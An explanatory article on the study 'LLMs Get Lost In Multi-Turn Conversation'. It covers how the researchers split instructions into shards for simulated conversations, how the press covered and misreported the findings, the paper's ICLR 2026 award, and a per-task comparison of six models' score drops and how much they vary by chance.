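# How six AI models, from GPT-4.1 to Llama 4, compared in multi-turn conversations

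## The study and the six models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers gave each model the same tasks in two ways, once as a single complete message and once in pieces over a conversation. All six scored lower in conversation, by roughly a third or more. Scores for o3 and DeepSeek R1, which the researchers classed as reasoning models, fell about as much as the others.

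Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research and Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou of Salesforce Research tested 15 models on six kinds of task, from writing Python functions to summarizing documents. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance fell by an average of 39% in multi-turn conversations. The study used more than 200,000 simulated conversations, which cost around $5,000 to run. The researchers posted the paper as a preprint on 9 May 2025 and published the peer-reviewed version under the same title at a conference the following spring (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026).

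Most tests of language models give the model everything it needs in one message and score its single answer. But studies of chat logs cited by Laban and colleagues found that people often send incomplete requests. In most multi-message tests before 2025, each message contained a small task that could be graded separately, so a model seldom had to combine facts from different messages into one answer. Those tests also tended to use different tasks from the single-message ones, which made it hard to tell whether a low score came from the conversation or the task. Running the same tasks both ways shows how much the conversation itself affects the score.

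### Terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It produces a reply by predicting one token after another. The software chooses each token partly by chance from several likely ones, so the same question can get different replies.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Some developers release "open weights", meaning that anyone can download these numbers and, with powerful enough computers, run the model for as long as they like. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through an app or an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the model. A company can shut off a closed model at any time, which could prevent researchers from repeating an experiment that used it.

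A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. At each new turn, a chatbot normally gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. So in the study, the model still had the facts from earlier messages when it answered. The conversations were also not especially long, since Laban and colleagues kept every task under 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 English words) and most fitted within 8,000 tokens. The longest task, summarization, was too long for two smaller models, but not for any of the six compared here.

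A request is underspecified when it does not yet contain all the information needed for a correct answer. In one arithmetic problem from the preprint, a boy named Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In Laban and colleagues' conversational version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, which is not enough information to answer. The rate, the target and the melting come in separate later messages. A model that answers after learning the rate and the target, but before learning about the melting, will say three hours, which looks like a complete answer but is wrong.

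A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, often in text the user never sees. This takes more computing time, but it might help with a problem like Jay's, because a model that works through the question first has a chance to notice what is missing. Laban and colleagues included two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, partly to find out whether it does. They applied the label only to those two, which is open to dispute.

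### From preprint to prize

The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds* led with the paper's 39% figure. Library Learning Space (2025), which reposted the article, dates it to 28 May 2025, less than three weeks after the preprint appeared.

A second, wider round of coverage came in February 2026. Windows Central's *Even Microsoft says that AI chatbots get dumber the longer you talk* named the six models and credited a site called NeuroNad for the story. It added that extra reasoning had not prevented the decline in o3 and DeepSeek R1. Other outlets then covered the story, including RBC-Ukraine in *AI chatbots get dumber?* on 23 February.

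News coverage got some details wrong and left others unclear. The phrase "the longer you talk" implies that length causes the drop in performance, but Laban and colleagues saw it in conversations of only two turns if the first message left something out. Readers of Windows Central could easily miss that the 200,000 conversations were simulations in which another language model played the user. RBC-Ukraine listed "GPT-4", an older model that was not in the study, instead of GPT-4.1. It also reported that overall performance fell by only 15%, which was the drop in the models' best runs. The average drop was far larger.

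The age of the models was a bigger problem for readers in February 2026. The four with dates in their version names go back to between February and April 2025, so the news was about systems already ten months to a year old. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February, though it remained available through the API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 19 February as the day the company retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own platforms, exactly a year after the date in the model's version name. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in place of o3 and GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-4.1, Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google offers Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model.

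None of this makes the February reports wrong about what the researchers found, but a reader could easily have thought they described the chatbots available at the time. Some evidence on those chatbots came at the end of the month, when The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* described a retest of newer models. Laban's team gave them the same six kinds of task and again saw a large drop, though a somewhat smaller one.

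*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* was one of two papers to win an award at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main yearly meetings for machine-learning research. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) named the winners on 23 April in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*. The conference accepted 5,357 of 19,525 submissions that year (ICLR, 2026). The award's official title is "Outstanding Paper", but Microsoft Research (2026) calls it a "Best Paper Award" on its page for the study, as do some other sources.

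The committee of twelve researchers started with 36 candidates, cut them to five after consulting specialists in each paper's area, and then voted. Kamath and colleagues especially praised the experimental design. They acknowledged concerns raised during the deliberations about the use of dated models, but said the committee still thought the method and conclusions were relevant to the newest ones. This informed opinion carries some weight, but the committee ran no tests of its own, so the retest by Laban's team is better evidence on this point.

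### Which versions the researchers tested

Companies often sell several versions of a model under one name, and the versions can behave differently. The exact versions below come from an appendix by Laban and colleagues.

| Model | Maker | Version tested | Weights | Called a reasoning model in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Closed | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | Closed | No |
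| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | Closed | No |
| o3 | OpenAI | o3-2025-04-16 | Closed | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | No version given | Open | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E | Open | No |

The model in the last row is Llama 4 Scout. Press reports such as Windows Central's called it "Llama 4", which is the name of a family of models. The study did not test Maverick, the larger model that Meta released alongside Scout, so any result reported for "Llama 4" applies only to Scout. Maverick might have done better or worse.

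The study tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled "preview", an early release that Google put out for developers to try. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a third-party record of the model's history, dates the finished release to 17 June 2025, more than a month after the preprint. Google may have changed the model's behavior in between, so the study's score may not apply to the finished release.

The appendix lists no version for DeepSeek R1, which is made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers accessed R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that hosts models from many developers. They used a similar host, Together AI, for Llama 4 Scout. They accessed GPT-4.1 and o3 through the OpenAI and Microsoft APIs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's.

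The experiment is becoming harder to repeat exactly, as Laban and colleagues expected. OpenAI will shut off API access to o3 on 11 December 2026 and to GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is no longer available on Anthropic's own platforms, although Bedrock sets its own retirement dates. It is less clear how long Gemini 2.5 Pro will remain available. In September 2026 Google closed the 2.5 models to new users and promised to keep serving existing users until further notice, but *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists a shutdown on 1 December. These notices concern a later version than the March 2025 preview. Anyone who has downloaded the weights for DeepSeek R1 or Llama 4 Scout can keep running those models.

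The other nine models in the study were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, OLMo 2 13B from the research institute AI2, Phi-4 from Microsoft and Command A from Cohere. Laban and colleagues wanted a range of sizes, from about 8 billion to more than 300 billion weights, and a mix of open and closed models.

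The six models the press picked out are mostly well known, but they aren't the six best. On complete instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored higher on average than DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Llama 4 Scout. The paper itself may have influenced the choice, since the opening figure of the conference version names five of the six, all but Llama 4, and no other models.

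## How a single instruction was turned into a conversation

Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing tests, which came with correct answers and scoring methods. They split each instruction into pieces, called shards, that a user could send in separate messages.

### From instruction to shards

The method splits an instruction into shards. The first shard contains the main request, and each later shard adds one detail needed to answer it correctly. Together they must include everything the answer depends on. The researchers also wanted as many shards as possible, in wording close to the original, and the later ones had to make sense in any order.

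The problem about Jay's snowballs comes from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,700 elementary math word problems. The original is three sentences long and ends with the question. Laban and colleagues turned it into five shards, which read roughly as follows:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60 altogether.
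5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

The second shard has no effect on the answer, but the other four all matter.

In the first of four steps, GPT-4o marked the separate pieces of information in the original instruction, and the researchers discarded any instruction with fewer than three pieces. GPT-4o then rewrote each piece as something a person might type in a chat and moved the main request to the front.

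The third step was a trial run to check that no information had been lost. A model answered three versions of the instruction ten times each: the original, the shards as a single bulleted list, and the same list with the later shards shuffled. The researchers kept the instruction only if the average score on each list was at least 80% of the average on the original. If the original averaged 90, for example, both lists had to average at least 72.

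Finally, two researchers reviewed every set by hand and merged, split, reordered or reworded shards that seemed unnatural. The snowball problem needed only small changes, such as "He wants 60 snowballs" becoming "He's trying to get to 60 total." Preparing 100 instructions took about three hours of manual work. A few flaws remain. For example, the last shard of the paper's music playlist request begins "So that leaves 15 minutes", which makes sense only after the shard before it.

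### The simulated conversation

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, plays the user in most of the conversations. It has all the shards and the conversation so far, and at each turn it picks the most suitable shard and rewords it to fit the conversation. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can give the rate next, whereas a fixed script might have moved on to the melting.

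GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven types. An answer attempt contains a complete proposed solution. A clarification is one short question, and an interrogation is several questions at once. A discussion talks through the problem without solving it, and a hedge gives different answers for different assumptions. The last two types are refusals and empty replies. Only answer attempts receive a score. GPT-4o-mini first extracts the answer, such as a number or a block of code, so that any surrounding explanation does not interfere with scoring.

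Suppose a model is told Jay's rate and his target and replies that he needs three hours. This answer attempt scores 0, and the simulated user then mentions the melting. If the model now says five hours, it scores 100. If it repeats three hours or gives another wrong answer, it scores 0 again. The conversation ends after a correct answer or when no shards are left, and the model's best attempt counts as its score for the whole conversation.

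Before the first turn, the model under test receives a short system message with background information, such as the layout of a database or a list of available tools. In most tasks, the model gets no warning that the user will supply information gradually.

### Three ways to give the same information

The main experiment compares three settings. In the full setting, the model receives the original instruction in one message. In the sharded setting, it receives the shards over several turns, at most one per turn. In the concatenated setting, it receives all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list with an instruction to take every point into account.

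This third setting is a control for the rewording. It gives the model the same reworded text as a list, without the conversation, so if the rewording lost or blurred something, scores should drop here too. Concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of full scores across the 15 models, so rewording explains very little of the 39% drop in the sharded setting.

Some of that closeness arose because the researchers had already discarded instructions that failed the 80% check. But they used GPT-4o for the automated checks, which did not guarantee that 14 other models would also handle the list. The control also has a smaller gap, because the simulated user rewords each shard again during the conversation and the bulleted list does not include those changes.

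The control also cannot separate the effect of having several turns from the effect of missing information in the early turns, since the sharded setting combines both. To test the first effect alone, Laban and colleagues ran a small extra test in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document two sentences at a time. Each pair of sentences can be translated without knowing what comes next. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once, which suggests that having several turns is not enough to cause the drop.

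### The six tasks

The researchers chose three tasks that produce code or commands, and three that produce numbers or ordinary text.

| Task | What the model produces | Source of the instructions | Instructions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | HumanEval and LiveCodeBench | 100 | 100 if it passes all the tests, otherwise 0 |
| Database | A query in SQL, a language for retrieving data | Spider | 107 | 100 if it returns the same results as a reference query, otherwise 0 |
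| Actions | Commands to other software, such as a music app | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 105 | 100 if the commands are equivalent to the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Math | A number | GSM8K | 103 | 100 if it matches the reference answer, otherwise 0 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | ToTTo | 120 | 0 to 100, by similarity to human-written captions |
| Summary | A bulleted summary of 20 documents, with citations | Summary of a Haystack | 92 | 0 to 100, by content and citations |

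The selection leaves out the simplest problems. More than two-thirds of the 164 HumanEval problems did not produce usable shards, often because they contained too little to split. The researchers excluded the Spider queries marked "easy" for the same reason.

Captions and summaries need graded scores because there is no single correct answer. For captions, the study uses BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and short phrases a caption shares with reference texts. A good caption can use different words from the references, so even strong models score far below 100. For summaries, another language model scores whether the bullet points cover the main findings and cite the right documents. This measure tends to reward length, and models often exceeded the 300-word limit in conversation, so the researchers trimmed longer summaries to fit.

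These two tasks also work differently in the sharded setting. They have no GPT-4o-mini user because there is nothing to choose or reword. At each turn, the model receives a new part of the table's description, or two more documents, and has to produce an updated caption or summary. Every reply counts as an answer attempt.

The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model and setting to allow for chance differences between replies. Roughly 600 instructions, three settings and 15 models make about 270,000 conversations, which is consistent with the paper's figure of "more than 200,000". The total cost was about $5,000, or around two cents per conversation, far less than paying people to play the user would have cost.

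### How well the simulation followed its own rules

Laban and colleagues read a sample of sharded conversations from the four tasks with a simulated user. They judged about 98% of them valid, meaning that any errors by GPT-4o-mini had not spoiled the result. The share was 100% for actions and database queries and 96% for code and math. The simulated user revealed exactly one shard, in full, about 96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini labeled about 95% of replies correctly and extracted about 97% of answers correctly.

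The sample size is unclear because it is given as several hundred conversations in the main text, 200 in the appendix, and 100 in the caption of the results table. The discrepancy matters little here. Even if 98 of only 100 conversations were valid, the true share of faulty ones would probably be no more than about 7%, which is too small to produce a 39% drop. But the inspection checked only whether the simulation followed its rules, not whether the rules were fair to the models or resembled real use.

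### Choices that help or hurt the models

Models have an advantage in the sharded setting because they can answer at every turn and keep their best score, while in the other two settings they get one chance. A model that guesses "five hours" before hearing about the melting, perhaps because it saw this public problem during training, gets full credit. The conversation also stops at the first correct answer, so the model cannot later replace it with a wrong one. A real user who does not know the answer would not know when to stop.

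Other rules may disadvantage a careful model. The instructions for GPT-4o-mini describe the user as "inherently lazy" and include a rule against being proactive. If the model asks for Jay's rate, his target and anything else that might matter, it gets at most one of those facts in reply. A model that guesses also gets one new fact per turn, so asking good questions helps little beyond giving the model some influence over which fact comes next. Most people would probably answer more than one of three clear questions.

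Once the simulated user has revealed the last shard, the model gets only one more reply. If it uses that reply to ask whether there is anything else it should know, it scores 0 unless an earlier attempt was correct. Laban and colleagues do not report how often this happened. It probably mattered most in code and math, since models usually attempted an answer from the first turn in the other four tasks.

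The models were not told that more information was coming. Laban and colleagues accept that a warning would probably change the models' behavior, but argue that it would be unrealistic because a chatbot does not normally know this in advance. This is a reasonable way to measure default behavior, though the models might do better with guidance. When the researchers did give GPT-4o a short warning, its average score rose by only about one point.

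*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and Feng, 2026) argues that the gap comes from ambiguity in the conversation itself, and that bigger models or better training alone cannot close it. This fits the early turns, when no model could know that Jay's snowballs melt. It is less convincing for the last turn, because by then the model has received every shard, and models do well with the same shards in a list.

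The caption and summary tasks help show how much these choices matter. They have no lazy simulated user, the model knows from the start that it must keep updating its work, and asking a question does not use up its chance to answer. Across all the models tested, scores on these two tasks still fell by an average of about 35% in the sharded setting, compared with about 41% on the other four. The tasks differ in other ways, so the simulated user may not explain the difference between these averages, but the drop clearly does not depend on having one.

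### Would real conversations go worse?

Laban and colleagues think their results probably underestimate the problem. The first message in each simulated conversation makes the goal clear, and the user always supplies every necessary fact eventually. Real people misunderstand terms, give up in frustration and sometimes ask for impossible things. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) points out that they also change what they want as a conversation goes on, whereas Jay's target stays at 60.

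The researchers concede that splitting instructions so finely is unrealistic and "potentially adversarial", but they point out that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two shards. They also cite an earlier study in which people who had to pass a complete problem on to a chatbot included all of it only 34% of the time. That study supports the idea that people leave things out, but not that they usually send one fact per message.

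The most direct evidence for the researchers' view comes from *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous et al., 2025), a follow-up that Laban and Neville helped write. Naous and colleagues trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT so that it would write like a user instead of an assistant. In simulated coding and math conversations, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when a standard chatbot model played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that chatbots simulate users poorly because they are too clear and cooperative.

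But a lower score might mean that the simulated user is worse at explaining the problem, not that it is more realistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. They rated how closely each simulated user matched people's behavior and judgments, on a scale where agreement between groups of people scored 92.7. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. UserLM-8b sometimes forgot its role and introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates with such specialized models to trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism. If the same thing happened in the coding and math conversations, part of GPT-4o's fall to 57.4% came from a poor simulated user.

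The same study also gives the researchers' view some support. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but more often with most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". One of their main explanations is that chatbots playing customers give all the relevant details at the start. Laban's team specifically prevented that, so their simulated user may not be easier than a real person in the same way. Zhou's team also warn that their findings may not apply to coding.

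Another study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that simulated users can both understate and overstate how often an agent succeeds with people. The researchers asked people in four countries to complete online-shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. On tasks where the agent always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with those people. Chance may explain part of the first result, because the researchers chose the hardest tasks using only five simulated runs of each.

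Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing only the model that played the user could change the agent's success rate by about nine percentage points. Laban's team used GPT-4o-mini to play the user throughout the main experiment. This choice should affect the size of the drop more than the comparisons between the 15 models, since they all faced the same simulated user. A different one might suit some models better than others, though.

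These criticisms apply to a wide range of research. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers ways of testing simulated users, lists the study by Laban's team among those that rely on them and notes that no existing benchmark systematically tested whether simulated users were good substitutes for people. The concern does not seem to have counted heavily against the Laban paper at ICLR. Kamath and colleagues described its setting as closer to real-world use than ordinary tests, and the only concern they mentioned publicly was the age of the models.

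The claim that real conversations would go worse is plausible but unproven. Real users can be confusing in ways that the simulation leaves out, but they can also answer three questions at once or give a model another chance. The peer-reviewed version elsewhere more cautiously describes the experiment as a controlled stress test, not a direct measurement of conversations with real users. The experiment also covers only English text and tasks with answers that are fairly easy to score, so it does not show what happens in other kinds of tasks, such as creative writing. Settling the question would require people to work through the same six tasks with the same models, which would be easier to set up with the experiment's code, provided in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

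## How the six models' average scores compare

All six models scored lower on every task when the information arrived over several turns. Each cell in the table below shows the model's average score in the full setting, followed by its average in the sharded setting. Laban and colleagues calculated each average from roughly 1,000 runs, ten for each of about 100 instructions.

| Model | Code | Database | Actions | Math | Data-to-text | Summary |
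|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 → 72.6 | 93.0 → 46.0 | 94.7 → 62.9 | 91.7 → 70.7 | 54.6 → 28.6 | 26.5 → 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 → 68.1 | 97.3 → 43.8 | 97.8 → 36.3 | 90.2 → 64.3 | 54.8 → 46.2 | 31.2 → 24.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 → 65.6 | 93.9 → 34.9 | 95.4 → 33.3 | 85.4 → 70.0 | 45.6 → 35.1 | 29.3 → 23.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 → 53.0 | 92.0 → 35.4 | 89.8 → 60.2 | 81.6 → 63.1 | 40.2 → 21.7 | 30.7 → 26.5 |
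| DeepSeek R1 | 99.4 → 70.9 | 92.1 → 31.5 | 97.0 → 47.5 | 95.5 → 67.3 | 27.0 → 20.0 | 26.1 → 17.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.9 → 46.4 | 92.7 → 27.1 | 98.0 → 69.9 | 96.3 → 67.0 | 35.2 → 26.1 | 13.7 → 12.3 |

On the first four tasks, a score is the percentage of runs that produced a correct answer. GPT-4.1 wrote a working function in 96.6% of runs when given a complete instruction and in 72.6% of runs in conversation. Captions and summaries can earn partial credit, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 54.8 for captions is not the percentage it got right.

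Llama 4 Scout had both the smallest drop in the table, 1.4 points on summaries, and the largest, 65.6 points on database queries. All six models got worse on every task. Laban and colleagues write that this was true of all 15 models, but Command A's caption score rose from 27.7 to 27.9, the one exception among 88 pairs of scores.

### How much of its score each model kept

Points lost are hard to compare between tasks. A loss of ten points would be modest for database queries, where all six models start above 90, but it would wipe out most of Scout's summary score. Laban and colleagues therefore divide each sharded score by the full score for the same task, then average the six percentages. The result is the model's retained share. For GPT-4.1 the calculation goes as follows:

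- Code: 72.6 ÷ 96.6 = 75.2%
- Database: 46.0 ÷ 93.0 = 49.5%
- Actions: 62.9 ÷ 94.7 = 66.4%
- Math: 70.7 ÷ 91.7 = 77.1%
- Data-to-text: 28.6 ÷ 54.6 = 52.4%
- Summary: 13.3 ÷ 26.5 = 50.2%

These six percentages average 61.8%, so GPT-4.1's performance fell by 38.2%. The paper reports that Llama 4 Scout retained 66.1% of its performance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.5%, o3 64.1% and DeepSeek R1 60.8%. The six models therefore lost between 34% and 39% of their performance, or 36% on average.

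Scout has the highest retained share of all 15 models, 66.1%, even though its average full score is the lowest of these six. Much of this is due to the method, because converting scores to percentages gives low scores as much weight as high ones.

### What the concatenated scores add

Rewording was not the main cause of the drop for these six models either. In the concatenated setting, where they received all the shards in one list, they kept almost all of their full scores or exceeded them: 91.0% for Scout, 97.9% for GPT-4.1, 98.1% for o3, 100.1% for Gemini, 100.4% for Claude and 103.6% for R1.

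R1 and Claude average above 100% only because they wrote better captions from the list. R1's caption score rose from 27.0 to 36.7, and Claude's from 45.6 to 53.3. Without captions, both models average about 97%. The last caption shard contains ten example captions, while the paper's description of the original instruction doesn't mention any. The examples may have shown the two models what style to aim for, though the other four gained little or nothing from them.

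Rewording lowered some of the code and database scores more. Scout's code score fell from 73.9 to 60.3 with the list and then to 46.4 in conversation, so about half of the total drop occurred without any conversation. On database queries, Claude, o3 and Scout each lost between 9 and 12 points with the list and a further 47 to 54 points in conversation.

One way to allow for this is to compare the sharded scores with the concatenated ones instead of the full ones. Calculated this way from the paper's table, Scout retains 72.6% of its score, Claude 65.2%, o3 65.0%, Gemini 64.3%, GPT-4.1 63.3% and R1 59.1%. Scout's share is noticeably higher than when measured against the full scores, while the others change by less than two points. Rewording explains a good part of Scout's drop but almost none of the average drop for the other five.

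### The ranking depends on the measure

Retained share measures how much a model's performance drops in a conversation. Someone choosing between the six models would probably care more about the sharded score, which measures how well a model does in one, and the models rank differently by that score. In the next table, the retained share over six tasks comes directly from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from the paper's scores.

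| Model | Mean full score | Mean sharded score | Retained share, six tasks | Retained share without summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 47.3 | 64.5% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3 | 43.8 | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| o3 | 70.1 | 43.3 | 64.1% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.9 | 42.4 | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.3 | 41.5 | 66.1% | 61.4% |

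GPT-4.1 has the highest mean sharded score but ranks fifth by retained share. Llama 4 Scout has the lowest mean sharded score but the highest retained share. Without the summary task, GPT-4.1 ranks first by retained share and o3 ranks last.

Scout's summary score started low, at 13.7, and fell only to 12.3 in conversation. It kept 89.8% of its score, the highest share of the six models on that task, but its summaries in conversation were still the worst. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher in conversation, at 13.3, but kept only 50.2% because it had started at 26.5.

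If Scout had kept the same share of its summary score as GPT-4.1 did, it would have scored 6.9 out of 100 on that task instead of 12.3. Its overall retained share would then be 59.5%, the lowest of the six models instead of the highest.

The summary task also favors o3, but more justifiably, because o3's summaries scored 26.5 in conversation, the highest of the six models. They scored 30.7 when o3 had complete instructions. Leaving summaries out of the ranking would ignore something o3 did well, so it would not necessarily be fairer.

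On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, GPT-4.1 kept 67.0% of its score, ahead of o3 at 61.0%, Claude at 59.5%, Scout at 58.2%, R1 at 56.2% and Gemini at 55.8%. Gemini comes last because these tasks exclude captions, its best result. GPT-4.1 averaged 63.1 on these tasks in conversation, while the other five averaged between 51 and 54.3. This is the clearest lead that any of the six has on a combined measure.

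### How large a difference has to be

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The scores would have come out a little differently with other instructions of the same kind, or with another ten runs of each. The paper's main results table gives no margins of error, so the estimates below are rough.

The margin of error for one score on a right-or-wrong task depends on how similar the results of an instruction's ten runs are. If all ten always ended the same way, 1,000 runs would carry no more information than 100, and a score near 50 would have a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. If every instruction were equally hard, all 1,000 runs would be independent and the margin would be about 3 points. The true margin must lie between the two.

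*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) measured the uncertainty in average scores for five smaller models on the same 103 math problems, again with ten runs of each. It used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing results to see how much the average varies. The sharded scores had margins of about 6 to 7 points either way. Phi-4, for example, scored 61.2, with a range from 54.6 to 67.8.

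If the six models have similar margins of error, a gap between two of them on a right-or-wrong task needs to be about 9 points to be meaningful. The real threshold may be slightly lower, because all the models received the same instructions and an unusually hard set would lower all their scores.

Averages over six tasks are steadier than single-task scores because chance errors partly cancel out. Assuming the margins of error for captions and summaries are half as large as for the other tasks, a mean sharded score is uncertain by a little over 2 points, and a difference between two such means by about 3. GPT-4.1's lead of 1.7 points over Gemini is too small to show which is better, but its lead of 5 points or more over the other four is probably real. Gemini is probably ahead of o3, R1 and Scout, and its lead over Claude is borderline. Claude, o3, R1 and Scout are within 2.3 points of each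 other, so their order means very little.

Retained shares are less certain because each one depends on two scores, and percentages based on the low caption and summary scores are unstable. If each task's percentage is uncertain by about 8 points, the difference between two models' overall shares is uncertain by 4 to 5 points. The gap between Scout in first place and R1 in last is 5.3 points. That is the widest of the 15 gaps between pairs of models, and the widest of many gaps tends to look large even when chance is the only cause. The ranking by retained share is therefore very unreliable.

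The six models' mean scores fell by 27 to 31 points, many times the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues also provide a more practical test, since three of their five models were in the original study: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Phi-4. They reran the math, database and actions tasks with the same shards and the same kind of simulated user. On sharded math, all three models scored 7 to 9 points higher than in the study by Laban's team. OLMo 2, for instance, scored 54.4 instead of 46.3. Across the three tasks, seven of the nine sharded scores were higher, and the largest difference was 14 points.

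Differences in the software that ran the models might explain this, but an unlucky choice of problems cannot, because the two teams used the same ones. The rerun suggests that repeating the experiment elsewhere can change a single score by the margin of error or more. It also confirms the main result. The three models' math scores fell by 31% to 38%, compared with the 41% to 42% that Laban's team found, and their database and actions scores fell by about half or more.

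### Strengths and weaknesses by task

#### Database queries

Database queries were the hardest task in conversation. All six models scored at least 92 with complete instructions, and none reached 50 in the sharded setting. On average, the models kept 39% of their scores on this task, compared with 54% on actions and about 70% to 75% on each of the other four. Without the database task, the six models' average drop would be 31% instead of 36%.

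In one example from the paper, the complete instruction asks for the names of stores that have more products than the average store. In the sharded version, the user first asks only for "large stores" and explains later what counts as large. A model that answers immediately has to guess the definition, which might make the task harder in conversation. Even a query that finds the right stores scores 0 if it returns an extra column.

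GPT-4.1 and Gemini did best, with 46.0 and 43.8. Llama 4 Scout did worst, falling from 92.7 to 27.1, and its gap from the top two is large enough to be convincing. Claude, o3 and R1 scored between 31.5 and 35.4, too close together to rank.

#### Actions

The models' scores differed most on Actions. In conversation, Scout scored 69.9, GPT-4.1 62.9, o3 60.2, R1 47.5, Gemini 36.3 and Claude 33.3. Gemini and Claude could do the task when they had all the information at once, scoring 97.8 and 95.4 with complete instructions and slightly higher with the concatenated list.

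The gap of more than 30 points between Scout and these two models is much too large to be chance. Scout scored higher even though it was the weakest of the six overall, with the lowest mean full score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller model from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell similarly, from 88.4 to 42.6. Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, scored 71.0, about the same as Scout. Two models per company is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that something in how each company trains its models matters more here than size or overall ability.

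The scoring may contribute to the gap. Laban and colleagues chose instructions with several subtasks, and the final answer must cover them all. For the paper's playlist request, the answer needs commands for both Taylor Swift and Maroon 5, each with the right number of minutes. A model that replied to the last message with only the Maroon 5 command would score 0, even if it had given the correct Taylor Swift command a turn earlier. A real music app might have carried out both commands and satisfied the user.

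The checker is also strict about format. Chen and colleagues found that it rejected some correct answers from OLMo 2 and Phi-4 because the models often wrote commands in the wrong format. After extra training that included the expected format, Phi-4 scored 89.0 in conversation, higher than the 74.5 it had scored with complete instructions before the training. Claude and Gemini could clearly use the format, given their scores with complete instructions, but they may have followed it less closely as the conversation went on. Chen's team did not test them, so it is unclear how many of their failures were wrong commands and how many were correct commands in the wrong format.

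#### Code

On code, Claude kept the largest share of its score in conversation, 84%, compared with 75% for GPT-4.1 and between 61% and 71% for the other four models. Claude scored 78.0 with complete instructions and 65.6 in conversation. GPT-4.1, Gemini and R1 all scored above 96 with complete instructions, and they still scored slightly higher than Claude in conversation. GPT-4.1 scored highest there, at 72.6, but the differences among these four models' conversation scores are within the margin of error.

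The other two, Scout and o3, were clearly weaker, scoring 46.4 and 53.0. Scout had a low score to begin with, while o3 lost 33.4 points, more than any other model.

#### Math

The six models' sharded scores were closest together on math, ranging from 63.1 for o3 to 70.7 for GPT-4.1. The gaps are too small to rank any model above another with confidence. Scout and R1 had the highest full scores, 96.3 and 95.5, but their sharded scores were in the middle of the group. Because the sharded scores are so close, the differences in retained share come mainly from the full scores. Claude retained 82%, the most of the six, partly because its full score was only 85.4.

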